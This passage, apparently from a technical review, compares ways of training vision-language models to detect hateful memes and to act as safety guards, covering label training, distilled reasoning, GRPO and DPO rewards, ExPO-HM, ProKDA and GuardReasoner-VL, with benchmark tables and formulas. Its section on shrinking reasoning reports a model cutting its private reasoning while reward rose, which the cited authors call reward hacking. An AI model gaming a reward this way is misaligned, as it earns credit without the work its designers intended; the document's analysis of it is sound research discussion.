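Mei and colleagues tested only one of these explanations, the quality of the reasoning, and only indirectly. They compared a 7B model trained on human-written explanations with one trained on yes-or-no labels. Both models reasoned at test time. The model trained on explanations scored lower on all three Hateful Memes tasks: 72.2 against 74.1 for the yes-or-no question, 51.6 against 58.2 for attack type, and 63.1 against 69.4 for target.

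The researchers attribute this to the explanations being "off-policy", meaning they differ from what the model would write itself. That can't be the whole cause, since training on the model's own reasoning also did worse than training on labels. Another weakness is that the human explanations cover 2,982 hateful memes and no harmless ones, so they give the model no examples of reasoning towards a harmless verdict. Training on the human explanations also left the explanation score at 5.0, so it didn't make the model's explanations more like human ones.

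*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) compares two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one trained on labels alone and the other on labels with machine-generated explanations. The comparison used four datasets: MuPHI, which covers implicit harm; Hateful Memes; and two collections of harmful memes, Harm-C about COVID-19 and Harm-P about US politics.

| Dataset | Macro-F1, labels only | Macro-F1, labels and explanations |
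|---|---|---|
| MuPHI | 90.0 | 78.4 |
| Hateful Memes | 60.4 | 61.9 |
| Harm-C | 74.2 | 38.3 |
| Harm-P | 66.0 | 54.3 |

Explanations lowered three of the four scores, two by more than 10 points and one by 36. (The paper's text gives 88.4 for label-only training on MuPHI, which still leaves a 10-point gap.) The Harm-C result looks more like a failed training run than a normal effect of reasoning. Its macro-F1 of 38.3 is about what a model would get on a two-way question by giving nearly every meme the same label, and the untrained model scored 44.8 when asked to reason. The label-only result on Hateful Memes is also suspiciously low, since Mei and colleagues got 75.0 from label training on the same base model. Different test sets and settings could account for part of that gap, but a better training setup might have changed the comparison.

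*From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025) found the opposite on MemeMind, another dataset of harmful memes. Training on labels alone gave 85.0% accuracy, and adding a chain of thought raised it to 87.4%. Recall improved most, from 82.0% to 87.5%, while precision rose by one point. Training on reasoning can therefore improve accuracy, and the large losses elsewhere probably depend on the quality of the reasoning and the training method.

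### Reasoning written by a stronger model

Kmainasi and colleagues tried to get better reasoning through distillation, in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning and a smaller model learned from it. GPT-4.1 received each meme with the annotation guidelines and the correct labels, and wrote the steps leading to the verdict. Human annotators who checked 200 of the Hateful Memes examples rated the reasoning about 4.6 out of 5 for faithfulness and plausibility. But because GPT-4.1 knew the answer in advance, it could write a convincing argument for a label it might not have reached on its own. The smaller model is not given the label at test time.

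The researchers trained three versions of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The first learned to give a label followed by an explanation. The second also learned finer labels, such as the type of attack, and the third added GPT-4.1's reasoning before the label.

| Training data | Hateful Memes: accuracy (%) / macro-F1 | ArMeme: accuracy (%) / macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and explanations | 77.0 / 0.75 | 64.2 / 0.43 |
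| The same, with finer labels | 78.1 / 0.77 | 69.3 / 0.51 |
| The same, with distilled reasoning | 79.2 / 0.78 | 70.3 / 0.54 |

With distilled reasoning, accuracy on Hateful Memes was 1.1 points higher, or about 22 more of the 2,000 test memes classified correctly. Even this small gain may come from extra training rather than the reasoning. In their March paper, Kmainasi and colleagues say they started the reasoning version from the finished version with finer labels, then trained it for up to three more epochs (passes through the data). To separate the two effects, they would have needed to give the version without reasoning the same extra training.

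The researchers note that the versions trained without distilled reasoning could still reason when judging new memes. Their training examples had empty think tags, which the researchers left out of the loss so that the model would keep its existing ability to reason. The last two rows therefore compare a model that learned from GPT-4.1's reasoning with one that didn't, and both may have reasoned before giving a verdict.

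Finer labels helped as much as distilled reasoning on Hateful Memes and much more on ArMeme, where they raised macro-F1 by 0.08, compared with 0.03 for reasoning. Language models wrote the finer labels for ArMeme too, by marking which of 23 propaganda techniques each meme used. More detailed labels may therefore provide some of the benefit expected from written reasoning, and they are much shorter.

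### Classifiers that write nothing

Kmainasi and colleagues also trained models that have a classification head and generate no text. On Hateful Memes, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with this head reached 78.0% accuracy, 1.2 points below the version trained on distilled reasoning. On ArMeme, it reached 76.6%, 6.3 points above the reasoning version, with a higher macro-F1 (0.594 against 0.54). Gemma-3-12B with a classification head reached 78.0% on Hateful Memes and 74.8% on ArMeme.

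The ArMeme gap is too large to be sampling noise on 1,134 test memes. But it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the head was on the Instruct version of Qwen3-VL and the reasoning model was the Thinking version. The head also had less information to learn from, since it received neither finer labels nor explanations. It may have succeeded because its entire training loss depends on the label, while the other models also had to learn to write an explanation of about 100 words. This difference may matter more on ArMeme, which has half as many training memes and two rare classes with about 200 examples each.

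A classifier can improve further if it is trained to separate memes that look alike. *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called RA-HMD, formerly LMM-RGCL. In the first of its two training stages, the vision-language model learns to output the single word "benign" or "hateful", while a small classifier learns to predict the same label from the model's internal representation. The two losses are added together.

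In the second stage, the researchers freeze the vision-language model and train only the small classifier and the layers that feed it. These layers turn each meme into a vector $g$. For each training meme, the system retrieves a very similar meme with the same label, $g^+$, and a very similar one with the opposite label, $g^-$. It then minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(g,\,g^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(g,\,g^+)} + e^{\mathrm{sim}(g,\,g^-)}},$$

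where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The loss falls as the meme moves closer to its match and away from its look-alike. This should suit Hateful Memes well, because its benign confounders are look-alikes with the opposite label.

Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on Hateful Memes was 63.2% without training, 78.6% after ordinary SFT on labels and 82.1% with the full method. On MAMI it was 58.5%, 72.4% and 79.9%. In the later ExPO-HM study, Mei and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and got F1 scores of 80.2 on Hateful Memes, 81.0 on MAMI and 77.8 on PrideMM. All three are higher than the same model's scores after ordinary label training, with or without reasoning.

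RA-HMD reaches these verdicts without writing any reasoning, but it can also generate an explanation when prompted. Its explanations scored 5.5 out of 10, compared with 5.0 for the ordinary label-trained model. A platform that needs explanations for human moderators could let the classifier decide and request an explanation only for flagged memes, though the explanation might not reflect how the classifier reached its verdict. ExPO-HM, which trains the reasoning itself with reinforcement learning, later did slightly better than RA-HMD on all three collections.

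### Small trained classifiers and large untrained models

Much larger models could in principle make training on labels unnecessary. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) tested four leading models of spring 2026, none trained for the task, on the 354 test images of HarMeme, the COVID-19 collection also called Harm-C. The token counts below are average output per meme.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Output tokens per meme |
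|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5 | 115 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4 | 409 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8 | 845 |

Sharma and Patil's classifier, MemePIVOT, averaged 88.0% over three training runs. It uses frozen image and text encoders from CLIP, an older and much smaller model that matches pictures with captions, and trains additional layers to link words to parts of the image. Qwen2.5-VL fine-tuned on labels reached 83.3%. BERT, a text-only model from 2018, averaged 75.8% after training, higher than three of the four large models. Because the test set has only 354 images, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 74.5% to 83.1%. Claude is probably worse than MemePIVOT on this task, but it is less certain that it is worse than the fine-tuned Qwen model.

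Sharma and Patil ran this test with thinking on. They used the high reasoning setting for every model except GPT-5.5, which ran on medium because it had done better at that setting on another benchmark. They prompted the models to output only 0 or 1, so any reasoning had to happen before the visible answer. The token counts suggest that the models differed greatly in how much they reasoned. Claude Opus 4.6 produced so few tokens that it can't have reasoned at length about most memes, while Kimi K2.6 wrote hundreds of tokens for a typical one.

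Accuracy fell as output length rose, but the four models are unrelated, so this isn't evidence that reasoning lowered accuracy. To test that, Sharma and Patil would have needed to run each model with thinking off as well. The results do show that a high reasoning setting didn't make up for the lack of task training.

The large models may have understood the memes better than their scores suggest. The prompt defined harmful content as anything that causes harm or could cause it, which leaves the threshold vague. A trained classifier can infer what the annotators counted as harmful from about 3,000 labelled memes, while a model without that training has to guess. A more detailed definition or some labelled examples in the prompt might have helped, although examples did little for older models. In the RA-HMD study by Mei and colleagues, four examples raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on HarMeme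 only from 64.1% to 67.2%, while SFT on labels raised it to 85.9%.

Sharma and Patil also report AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random harmful meme a higher score than a random harmless one. MemePIVOT reached 92.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 77.8%. This comparison is probably unfair to the large models, because a model that outputs only 0 or 1 can't rank memes by how harmful they seem. Its AUROC is the average of its accuracy on harmful memes and its accuracy on harmless ones.

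The advantage of training on labels can disappear when a model is tested on a different collection of memes. After training on PrideMM, MemePIVOT scored 76.9% on that collection but only 61.1% on Hateful Memes. Mei and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B scored 64.1% on Hateful Memes after SFT on HarMeme, barely above the 63.2% it scored without fine-tuning. Retrieval helped more than SFT alone. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, scored 48.5% on HarMeme after SFT on Hateful Memes. It scored 81.9% when the researchers instead trained it on Hateful Memes with RA-HMD and had it classify each new meme by a vote among similar labelled ones.

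## Training the reasoning with reinforcement learning

Most attempts at supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning about memes lowered models' accuracy. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model for reasoning that it writes itself. On hateful memes, simple versions do no better than training on labels alone. More elaborate versions do better, but they also give the model information that the label-trained models did not have.

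### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

GRPO scores each answer to a meme relative to the model's other answers to it. If answer $g$ in a group of $G$ answers earns reward $r_g$, its advantage is

$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage, including the reasoning, and lowers it for an answer with a negative one.

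Suppose the model writes four answers to a hateful meme, three concluding "hateful" and one "harmless". A correct verdict gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = 0.58, and the wrong one has (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73.

If all four answers are right, the mean is 1 and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that meme. Some versions add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The same happens when all four answers are wrong, even though the model has the most to learn from those memes. Four answers to a yes-or-no question often agree. If a model gets a meme right 90% of the time, all four will agree about 66% of the time. Sampling more answers helps, and Kmainasi and colleagues sample 16. But if the model is right 99% of the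 time, all 16 will still agree about 85% of the time.

A reward based only on whether the verdict is right can't distinguish good reasoning from a lucky guess, and neither could the filter that kept self-written reasoning if its verdict was right. Mei and colleagues argue that such a reward is too weak a signal to guide reasoning, and compare it to training human annotators with only yes-or-no labels.

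Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of answers. Mei and colleagues sampled answers from the starting model, then paired an answer with the right verdict, $y^+$, with one that had the wrong verdict, $y^-$. DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more probable, and the rejected one less probable, than the starting model did. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, while GRPO keeps sampling new answers as the model changes. DPO also learns nothing from a meme on which all the sampled answers agree, because they can't form a pair.

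### Plain GRPO and DPO compared with label training

The table shows F1 in percent on the yes-or-no question for the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL. The first two methods give a verdict without reasoning, and the other three reason first.

| Method | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on labels | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| RA-HMD | 80.2 | 81.0 | 77.8 |
| DPO | 73.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 |
| GRPO | 74.5 | 76.8 | 73.2 |
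| ExPO-HM | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |

On Hateful Memes, plain GRPO and DPO did no better than SFT on labels, and the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. On the other two collections, both did worse than SFT on labels. With the 3B model, the gap on Hateful Memes was larger, with GRPO scoring 63.4 and SFT on labels 71.9. Across the study's eight tasks and both model sizes, GRPO beat SFT on labels in one of sixteen comparisons, by 0.6 points.

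A shortage of labels doesn't explain this, because Mei and colleagues started both GRPO and DPO from a model already fine-tuned on detailed labels such as attack type and target. Compared with simply asking a label-trained model to reason, GRPO raised F1 from 72.8 to 76.8 on MAMI and from 68.3 to 73.2 on PrideMM. It recovered much of the accuracy lost when the model was asked to reason, but produced no net gain.

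The GRPO model's answers to the yes-or-no question averaged only 28 tokens, or about one sentence, so this experiment provides little evidence about whether long reasoning would help.

### How ExPO-HM trains a model

Mei and colleagues designed ExPO-HM to resemble the training of human moderators, who study a written policy and learn detailed categories before making overall judgments. ExPO-HM has three parts.

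The first stage is a warm-up on a policy manual. For each dataset, a person converts the annotation guidelines into a list of categories with short definitions. "Mocking", for instance, means belittling a group or making jokes about it. The model receives a meme with this list and learns through SFT to output the correct categories. It writes no reasoning at this stage. The definitions appear only in the warm-up prompts, so the model must later rely on what it learned from them.

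The second part of training uses GRPO and presents the questions in a fixed order. For the first half, the model answers only detailed questions about attack types and targets. The second half is split evenly between detailed and yes-or-no questions. Mei and colleagues tried several other schedules and found similar results as long as the detailed questions came first. With this order, the average answer to a yes-or-no question grew from 28 tokens to 52. The detailed questions probably also make identical rewards less common, because they have more possible answers and the scoring gives partial credit.

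The third part is an extra reward based on conditional decision entropy, which measures how uncertain the model still is about its verdict after writing its explanation. For an input $x$, an explanation $e$ and possible decisions $d$, it is

$$H(d\mid e,x) = -\sum_d \pi(d\mid e,x)\,\log_2 \pi(d\mid e,x).$$

The entropy is 1 bit if the model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, and 0 if it gives either answer a probability of 1.

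The reward depends on this entropy and on whether the verdict is right. It uses two thresholds, $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$ bits, which correspond to about 98.7% and 89% confidence in a yes-or-no verdict. A right verdict earns the maximum bonus, $w = 0.2$, if its entropy is at or below $a$, and the bonus falls steadily to zero at $b$. A wrong verdict gets a penalty of $\rho w$, with $\rho = 0.25$, if its entropy is at or below $a$. Above $a$, it earns a bonus that rises from zero to $w$ at $b$.

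| Verdict | Confidence | Entropy (bits) | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 95% | 0.286 | 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.286) / 0.4 | +0.107 |
| Right | 99% | 0.081 | full bonus | +0.200 |
| Wrong | 95% | 0.286 | 0.2 × (0.286 − 0.1) / 0.4 | +0.093 |
| Wrong | 99% | 0.081 | −0.25 × 0.2 | −0.050 |

(The published equations seem to multiply by $w$ twice. These figures follow the paper's statement that the bonus is at most $w$.)

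The model also earns 1 point for following the output format and 1 for a right verdict, so a right verdict always scores higher than a wrong one. At 95% confidence, the bonus is nearly the same for right and wrong verdicts. It differs clearly only when the model is almost certain.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so small differences in the bonus can have large effects. Suppose all four answers to a meme are right, three at 99% confidence and one at 95%. Without the bonus, each earns 2 points and the model learns nothing. With it, three earn 2.200 and one earns 2.107. The advantages are then 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last, the same as if the last answer had been wrong. The model therefore learns to prefer explanations that lead to more confident answers.

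But an explanation that begins by declaring the meme hateful will leave little doubt about the verdict, even if its argument is poor or untrue. Mei and colleagues defend entropy as a measure by comparing it with a language model's scores for the explanations. Across 60 results from different models and training methods, lower entropy went with higher scores (correlation −0.78). However, this comparison is between systems, and better training may improve both measures independently, so it doesn't show that one model's low-entropy explanations are better than its high-entropy ones.

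The reward also only partly achieved its aim of making the model uncertain when it is wrong. On the validation memes, ExPO-HM's average entropy was higher for wrong verdicts (0.048) than for right ones (0.019), as intended, whereas plain GRPO's was lower for wrong verdicts (0.226) than for right ones (0.278). But ExPO-HM's average of 0.048 means that more than half of its wrong verdicts were below the 0.1 threshold, where the reward penalises them for overconfidence.

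### What each part of ExPO-HM adds

Mei and colleagues added the parts one at a time to the 7B model. The first three columns are F1 scores on Hateful Memes, and the last is the score out of 10 that the language model gave the explanations.

| Training | Hateful or not | Attack type | Target | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 74.5 | 61.2 | 64.5 | 5.2 |
| With policy manual | 75.8 | 70.8 | 70.2 | 5.6 |
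| With detailed questions first | 78.4 | 74.3 | 76.1 | 5.8 |
| With entropy reward | 81.1 | 75.6 | 77.2 | 6.2 |

The total gain of 6.6 points on the yes-or-no question is too large to be sampling noise on 1,000 memes. The gains from individual steps, 1.3 to 2.7 points each, are less certain. The policy manual helped most with attack types, where it produced 9.6 of the 14.4 points gained. It had much less effect on the yes-or-no question, where the entropy reward and the order of the questions contributed more.

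ExPO-HM has a much smaller lead over RA-HMD, the retrieval-trained classifier that writes no reasoning. It scores 81.1 on Hateful Memes against RA-HMD's 80.2, a difference of about nine memes in a thousand that could easily be due to chance. ExPO-HM also leads by about a point on MAMI and PrideMM, so it is probably at least as accurate as RA-HMD. Without the entropy reward, however, it would have trailed RA-HMD on Hateful Memes by 1.8 points.

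The gains are clearer on detailed labels, for which RA-HMD has no results. Compared with SFT on labels, ExPO-HM raised F1 for attack type from 64.7 to 75.6 on Hateful Memes and from 63.1 to 73.0 on MAMI. Among the rarer attacks that SFT had handled badly, F1 rose from 12.2 to 60.0 for mocking and from 5.6 to 46.0 for claims of inferiority. The test set has only about 30 memes of each kind, but these gaps are large even for so few.

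Another experiment kept ExPO-HM's reinforcement learning the same and changed the warm-up. The model scored 73.3 on the yes-or-no question with no warm-up and 73.5 with a warm-up on yes-or-no labels. The model with the yes-or-no warm-up had scored 74.1 before reinforcement learning, so the extra training did not improve its score. With a warm-up on detailed labels, the model scored 78.9, and adding the definitions brought the score to 81.1.

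Human-written explanations also made a good starting point. SFT on them left the model at 72.2, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 79.2. A warm-up that lowers accuracy at first can still be useful, perhaps because it teaches the model what to look for and reinforcement learning corrects how it decides.

### A reward for explanations as well as verdicts

Kmainasi and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking with a different reward. The reward combines five scores, which cover the explanation for the reader as well as the verdict.

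| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Correct format | 0.35 |
| Correct label | 0.35 |
| Explanation similar to the reference text (METEOR) | 0.12 |
| Sufficiently long reasoning | 0.10 |
| Explanation close to 100 words | 0.08 |

This reward rarely gives every answer in a group the same score, because the explanations differ even when the labels agree. But on memes where the labels agree, nearly all of the signal concerns the wording or length of the explanations. The model may get better at writing the expected explanation without learning anything about which label is correct.

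Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on 2,000 unseen examples from the Hateful Memes dataset from every starting point the researchers tried. "Labels" here means a yes-or-no label and a written explanation.

| Starting model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Labels and detailed labels | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Labels, detailed labels and GPT-4.1's reasoning | 79.2 | 81.2 |

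After SFT, the model trained on GPT-4.1's reasoning led the models that never saw it by 1.1 points. After GRPO, it led by 0.1 points, or about two memes, so reasoning written by a stronger model added almost nothing once the model had learned from its own answers. The other models could still reason, so this result doesn't show that reasoning itself is useless.

The improvement over the untrained model came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. The best trained version flagged 12.5% of the harmless memes, down from 30.9%, but caught 72.9% of the hateful ones, barely more than the 72.0% the untrained model caught when it reasoned. If reasoning is meant to uncover hate that a quick judgment misses, this training did little to improve it.

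### Reasoning that shrinks during training

In their March paper, Kmainasi and colleagues report that the model that learned from GPT-4.1's reasoning produced much shorter outputs during GRPO while its reward kept rising. They attribute this to the model compressing its private reasoning and call it chain-of-thought collapse. The June paper reports the same pattern on ArMeme in every version that started from SFT and had no reward for reasoning length.

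The model probably shortened its private reasoning because the March reward scored the format, the label and the explanation, but not the reasoning itself. If a shorter chain led to the same label, the model received the same reward.

Kmainasi and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. That may be too harsh, since accuracy on Hateful Memes rose from 79.2% to 81.2% in the same run, even though the model wrote less. The result could equally mean that much of the copied reasoning was unnecessary. The March paper acknowledges that shorter outputs may have advantages for moderation.

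To stop the shrinking, the June paper adds the reward for sufficiently long reasoning. If $L$ is the length of the private reasoning, this component is

$$R_{\text{think}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L \ge 150,\\[2pt] \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{(L-150)^2}{2\times 50^2}\right) & \text{if } L < 150.\end{cases}$$

A reasoning chain of length 100 receives a reward of 0.61, one of length 50 receives 0.14, and an empty one receives almost nothing. The reward stops increasing at a length of 150, so it doesn't encourage padding. Because this reward has a weight of 0.10, leaving out the reasoning lowers the total reward by less than a third as much as getting the label wrong.

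The new component kept the length stable, and accuracy on Hateful Memes rose from 81.2% to 82.0%. That is 16 more correct verdicts out of 2,000, with one training run behind each figure, so it is weak evidence that longer reasoning helped. The two runs may also have used different reward weights. The 81.2% result had already appeared in the March paper, where the reward gave more weight to format and labels and less to explanations. If the researchers reused that result, some of the gain could come from the change in reward weights.

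On ArMeme, the thinking-length reward raised macro-F1 from 0.577 to 0.597, while accuracy fell from 72.9% to 72.6%. A further round of training on 2,000 unlabelled memes then raised macro-F1 to 0.612 and accuracy to 72.8%. In that round, the model wrote several answers for each meme and earned a reward for each answer that matched the majority.

Kmainasi and colleagues conclude that their reasoning model performs more evenly across the four ArMeme classes than a classifier does. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct with a classification head had a lower macro-F1 (0.594) but a much higher accuracy (76.6%), so it would suit a platform that cares about total errors better. Gemma's classification head had already matched the reasoning model's 0.597, however, so the advantage in macro-F1 depends on the last round of training. Based on the reported changes in recall, that round helped the model catch about five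 more propaganda memes and three more memes in the two smallest classes.

The same round of self-training had a worse effect on Hateful Memes. Accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 81.8%, but the share of hateful memes the model caught dropped from 72.9% to 64.4%. The model had become more likely to label memes harmless, and rewarding agreement with its own majority answer reinforced that tendency.

### Better reasoning or richer labels

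These systems do better than ordinary label training, but they add extra training information as well as reasoning. ExPO-HM learns from attack types, targets and written definitions, and Kmainasi and colleagues' model learns from written explanations. RA-HMD and the classification heads were trained only on class labels. Any of this extra information might have helped a model that doesn't reason.

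Neither Mei and colleagues nor Kmainasi and colleagues report a control in which a model receives the same detailed labels, definitions and amount of reinforcement learning but gives its verdict immediately. For ExPO-HM, this control would keep the policy manual and the order of the questions but remove the explanations from the answers. It could also keep the entropy reward, since a model's uncertainty about its verdict can be measured without an explanation. The reward would then resemble ordinary label training, which already makes the correct label more probable.

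Existing results on how much detailed labels help after reinforcement learning are partial and somewhat conflicting. In Mei and colleagues' experiments, a warm-up on detailed labels raised the score after reinforcement learning by more than five points. In Kmainasi and colleagues' experiments, detailed labels added only 0.7 points on Hateful Memes after GRPO. On ArMeme, detailed labels gave a large advantage after SFT, but it disappeared after GRPO, and the version trained without them finished with the higher macro-F1, 0.579 against 0.557.

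The written explanations may account for the difference. Kmainasi and colleagues trained their simplest version without detailed labels, but they did train it to write explanations. These often describe the target and the nature of the attack, so they may have given the model much of the information in the labels.

MemeGuard, the system in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, comes closer to the control. It first learns to describe memes, then learns from written reasoning and labels, and is finally trained with GRPO. The researchers also trained a comparison version that kept the first stage but used only yes-or-no labels in the other two. As mentioned earlier, accuracy was 85.0% with label training and 87.4% with reasoning. The test set has about 13,000 memes, so the difference is roughly 300 verdicts, which sampling noise can't explain.

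But the written reasoning in this dataset also includes labels for whether each of five kinds of harm, such as discrimination and violence, applies to the meme. During GRPO, the model is rewarded for getting these labels right. The version with reasoning therefore received five additional labels per meme. Training a version on those five labels without the surrounding prose would show how much the reasoning itself contributed.

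ProKDA (Xu et al., September 2026) treats learning from explanations separately from writing them at test time. The researchers observe that explain-then-detect methods can do worse than simple SFT, and attribute this to interference between learning to explain and learning to decide. They therefore train the two skills one after the other.

GPT-4o receives each training meme with its correct label and target, searches Wikipedia for background and writes an explanation of the text, the image and how they work together. The model being trained first learns to produce these explanations, then to answer only "yes" or "no". Finally, DPO trains it on the memes where it was least confident, with the right answer preferred and the opposite answer rejected. At test time, the model is prompted to answer only "Yes" or "No".

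The table shows macro-F1 on Hateful Memes. Only the model in the first row reasons before its verdict.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and label in one answer | 65.2 | 70.9 |
| Labels | 71.1 | 75.2 |
| Explanations, then labels | 76.0 | 81.8 |
| Labels, then DPO | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Explanations, then labels, then DPO | 80.2 | 83.4 |

The 7B model's score fell by 4.2 points when it had to write the explanations before its verdict, but rose by 6.6 points when it first learned from the same explanations and then answered directly. Reasoning before the verdict also did worse than training on labels on MAMI and PrideMM, for both model sizes. This is the best evidence so far that explanations can improve a moderation model mainly as training material.

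The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the explanatory prose. The explanation stage adds an extra round of training, and its training texts include the label and the group under attack. GPT-4o and Wikipedia also supply knowledge that the smaller model may have lacked. A fair control would give the model the same amount of training on the labels and attacked groups alone.

With the 7B model, ProKDA scores higher than ExPO-HM on all three collections: 83.4 against 81.1 on Hateful Memes, 83.1 against 82.3 on MAMI and 80.3 against 78.7 on PrideMM. With the 3B model, ProKDA leads by 5.5 points on Hateful Memes, but ExPO-HM leads by 2.6 on MAMI and the two are level on PrideMM. A model that answers in one word can evidently match one that reasons first, even one whose reasoning took considerable effort to train.

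### Whether the explanations help moderators

A platform might still want explanations for the people who review flagged posts, and ExPO-HM produces better ones than plain GRPO. GPT-4o mini compared both methods' explanations of hateful memes with human-written ones and scored ExPO-HM 6.2 out of 10 and GRPO 5.2. Some judges gave lower scores, such as GPT-5's 5.0 and 4.1, but all five language models that the researchers tried scored ExPO-HM higher.

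These scores partly measure accuracy. The reference explanations cover only hateful memes, and the judge also sees the model's verdict. In a reworded version of the instructions, Mei and colleagues told the judge to give at most 2 points if the model had called the meme harmless. A model that catches more hateful memes therefore tends to score higher, even if its explanations are no better written.

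Human ratings support the improvement, but the explanations still need a lot of editing. Three people rated each explanation for helpfulness from 0 to 4, where 2 means that a moderator could use it only after major edits and 3 means that light editing would be enough. The average was 1.6 for plain GRPO and 2.2 for ExPO-HM. The raters also judged whether the verdict followed from the explanation, and it did in 96% of GRPO's outputs and all of ExPO-HM's. The main weakness of GRPO's explanations was therefore that they said too little or got things wrong.

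Three students with experience of annotating hateful memes also rated ProKDA's explanations higher than the untrained model's. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose from 2.35 to 3.94 for informativeness and from 2.14 to 3.67 for soundness. Most of the gain came from the first training stage. However, ProKDA decides without writing an explanation, so any explanation a moderator asks for played no part in the verdict.

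Automatic measures are less convincing because some systems were trained to score well on them. GRPO raised the METEOR score of Kmainasi and colleagues' explanations from as low as 0.48 to 0.52, but METEOR was part of the reward. Similarly, MemeGuard's reward included BERTScore and two other similarity measures that its developers later used to evaluate its reasoning. Higher scores show that the training worked as intended, but readers may not find the explanations more useful.

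None of these studies measured whether explanations help moderators work faster or make fewer mistakes. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese and colleagues, 2024), which Mei and colleagues cite, reported that structured explanations make social media moderators faster. That supports giving moderators specific information, such as the type of attack, but it doesn't show that they benefit from a paragraph of free text. A model could label the target and the attack type without writing any reasoning. Those labels would need to be reliable, but even ExPO-HM gets the attack type wrong on about a quarter of the test memes.

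## Guard models that reason and guard models that only label

The effect of written reasoning is easier to measure in guard models for AI assistants than in meme moderation. The guard models' benchmarks contain more than 10,000 items, which makes small differences more meaningful, and several teams have each trained the same base model with and without reasoning. In most of these experiments, training on reasoning raises F1 by one or two points, but having the model write out its reasoning before each verdict may not raise it further.

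A guard for a vision-language assistant labels the user's request, the assistant's response or both. As with memes, text and image can each be harmless alone but harmful together. *OmniGuard* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the words "I want to fly" with a picture of a person standing on a rooftop, which together suggest suicidal intent. Some guards also label whether the assistant refused, name the type of harm or write an explanation. A label-only guard returns just the labels, or a probability of harm that the operator compares with a threshold.

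### How GuardReasoner-VL learns to reason

Liu and colleagues built GuardReasoner-VL in two sizes, starting from the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Their training corpus has about 123,000 samples, of which roughly half are text, 37% pair text with an image, and 11% are images alone. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, about 631,000 steps in total, or five per sample. It was given the correct labels and had to write reasoning that led to them without mentioning them. Like GPT-4.1 in Kmainasi and colleagues' work, it may therefore have justified labels it would not have chosen on its own.

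In the first stage, SFT teaches the model to write the steps and then the labels. Liu and colleagues then ran this model four times on every sample and kept the samples it got wrong every time. To make the data harder still, they joined pairs of these samples by concatenating the texts and merging the images into one. A joined sample counts as harmful if either original was harmful, so the model has to find a harmful part among harmless material. Joined samples make up a fifth of the 12,000 used in the second stage, reinforcement learning with GRPO.

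An answer in the right format earns 0.5 for each correct label, which gives a score $s$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. The final reward also depends on $l$, the length of the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$r = \frac{s - 1}{\min(l, \beta)^2}.$$

If both labels are right, the reward is 0 at any length. If one label is wrong and $\beta$ is 1, the reward is −8 for reasoning of length 0.25 and −2 for length 0.5. The penalty for a mistake is smaller after longer reasoning, so the reward encourages longer reasoning on samples the model gets wrong.

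GRPO can learn even from samples on which all the answers are wrong, because longer wrong answers still score better than shorter ones. Training therefore favours length whether or not it helps with the verdict. Liu and colleagues saw the 7B model's outputs grow during training. They also trained a version called Eco with $\beta$ set to 1/6, which removes any benefit from reasoning beyond a sixth of the scale. The 7B Eco model writes 180 tokens on average instead of 208, and its average F1 is 77.2 instead of 78.3.

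### What the 19-point margin measures

The 19.27% lead that Liu and colleagues report is a difference in F1 points, averaged over requests and responses. Their 7B guard scores 79.07 on requests and 77.58 on responses. The runner-up, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scores 56.53 and 61.58. They built their guard from that same model, so the margin measures the combined effect of all their training.

The other baselines that accept images are OpenAI's Moderation API, Microsoft's Azure Content Safety API, Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision and the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL. They are at a disadvantage because none of them was trained on Liu and colleagues' corpus. The image-only test set adds to this disadvantage because it is the 20% of the image collection that Liu and colleagues held back from training, and GuardReasoner-VL was trained on thousands of images from the same sources. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Meta designed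 to screen conversations, scored 0.48 out of 100 on that set.

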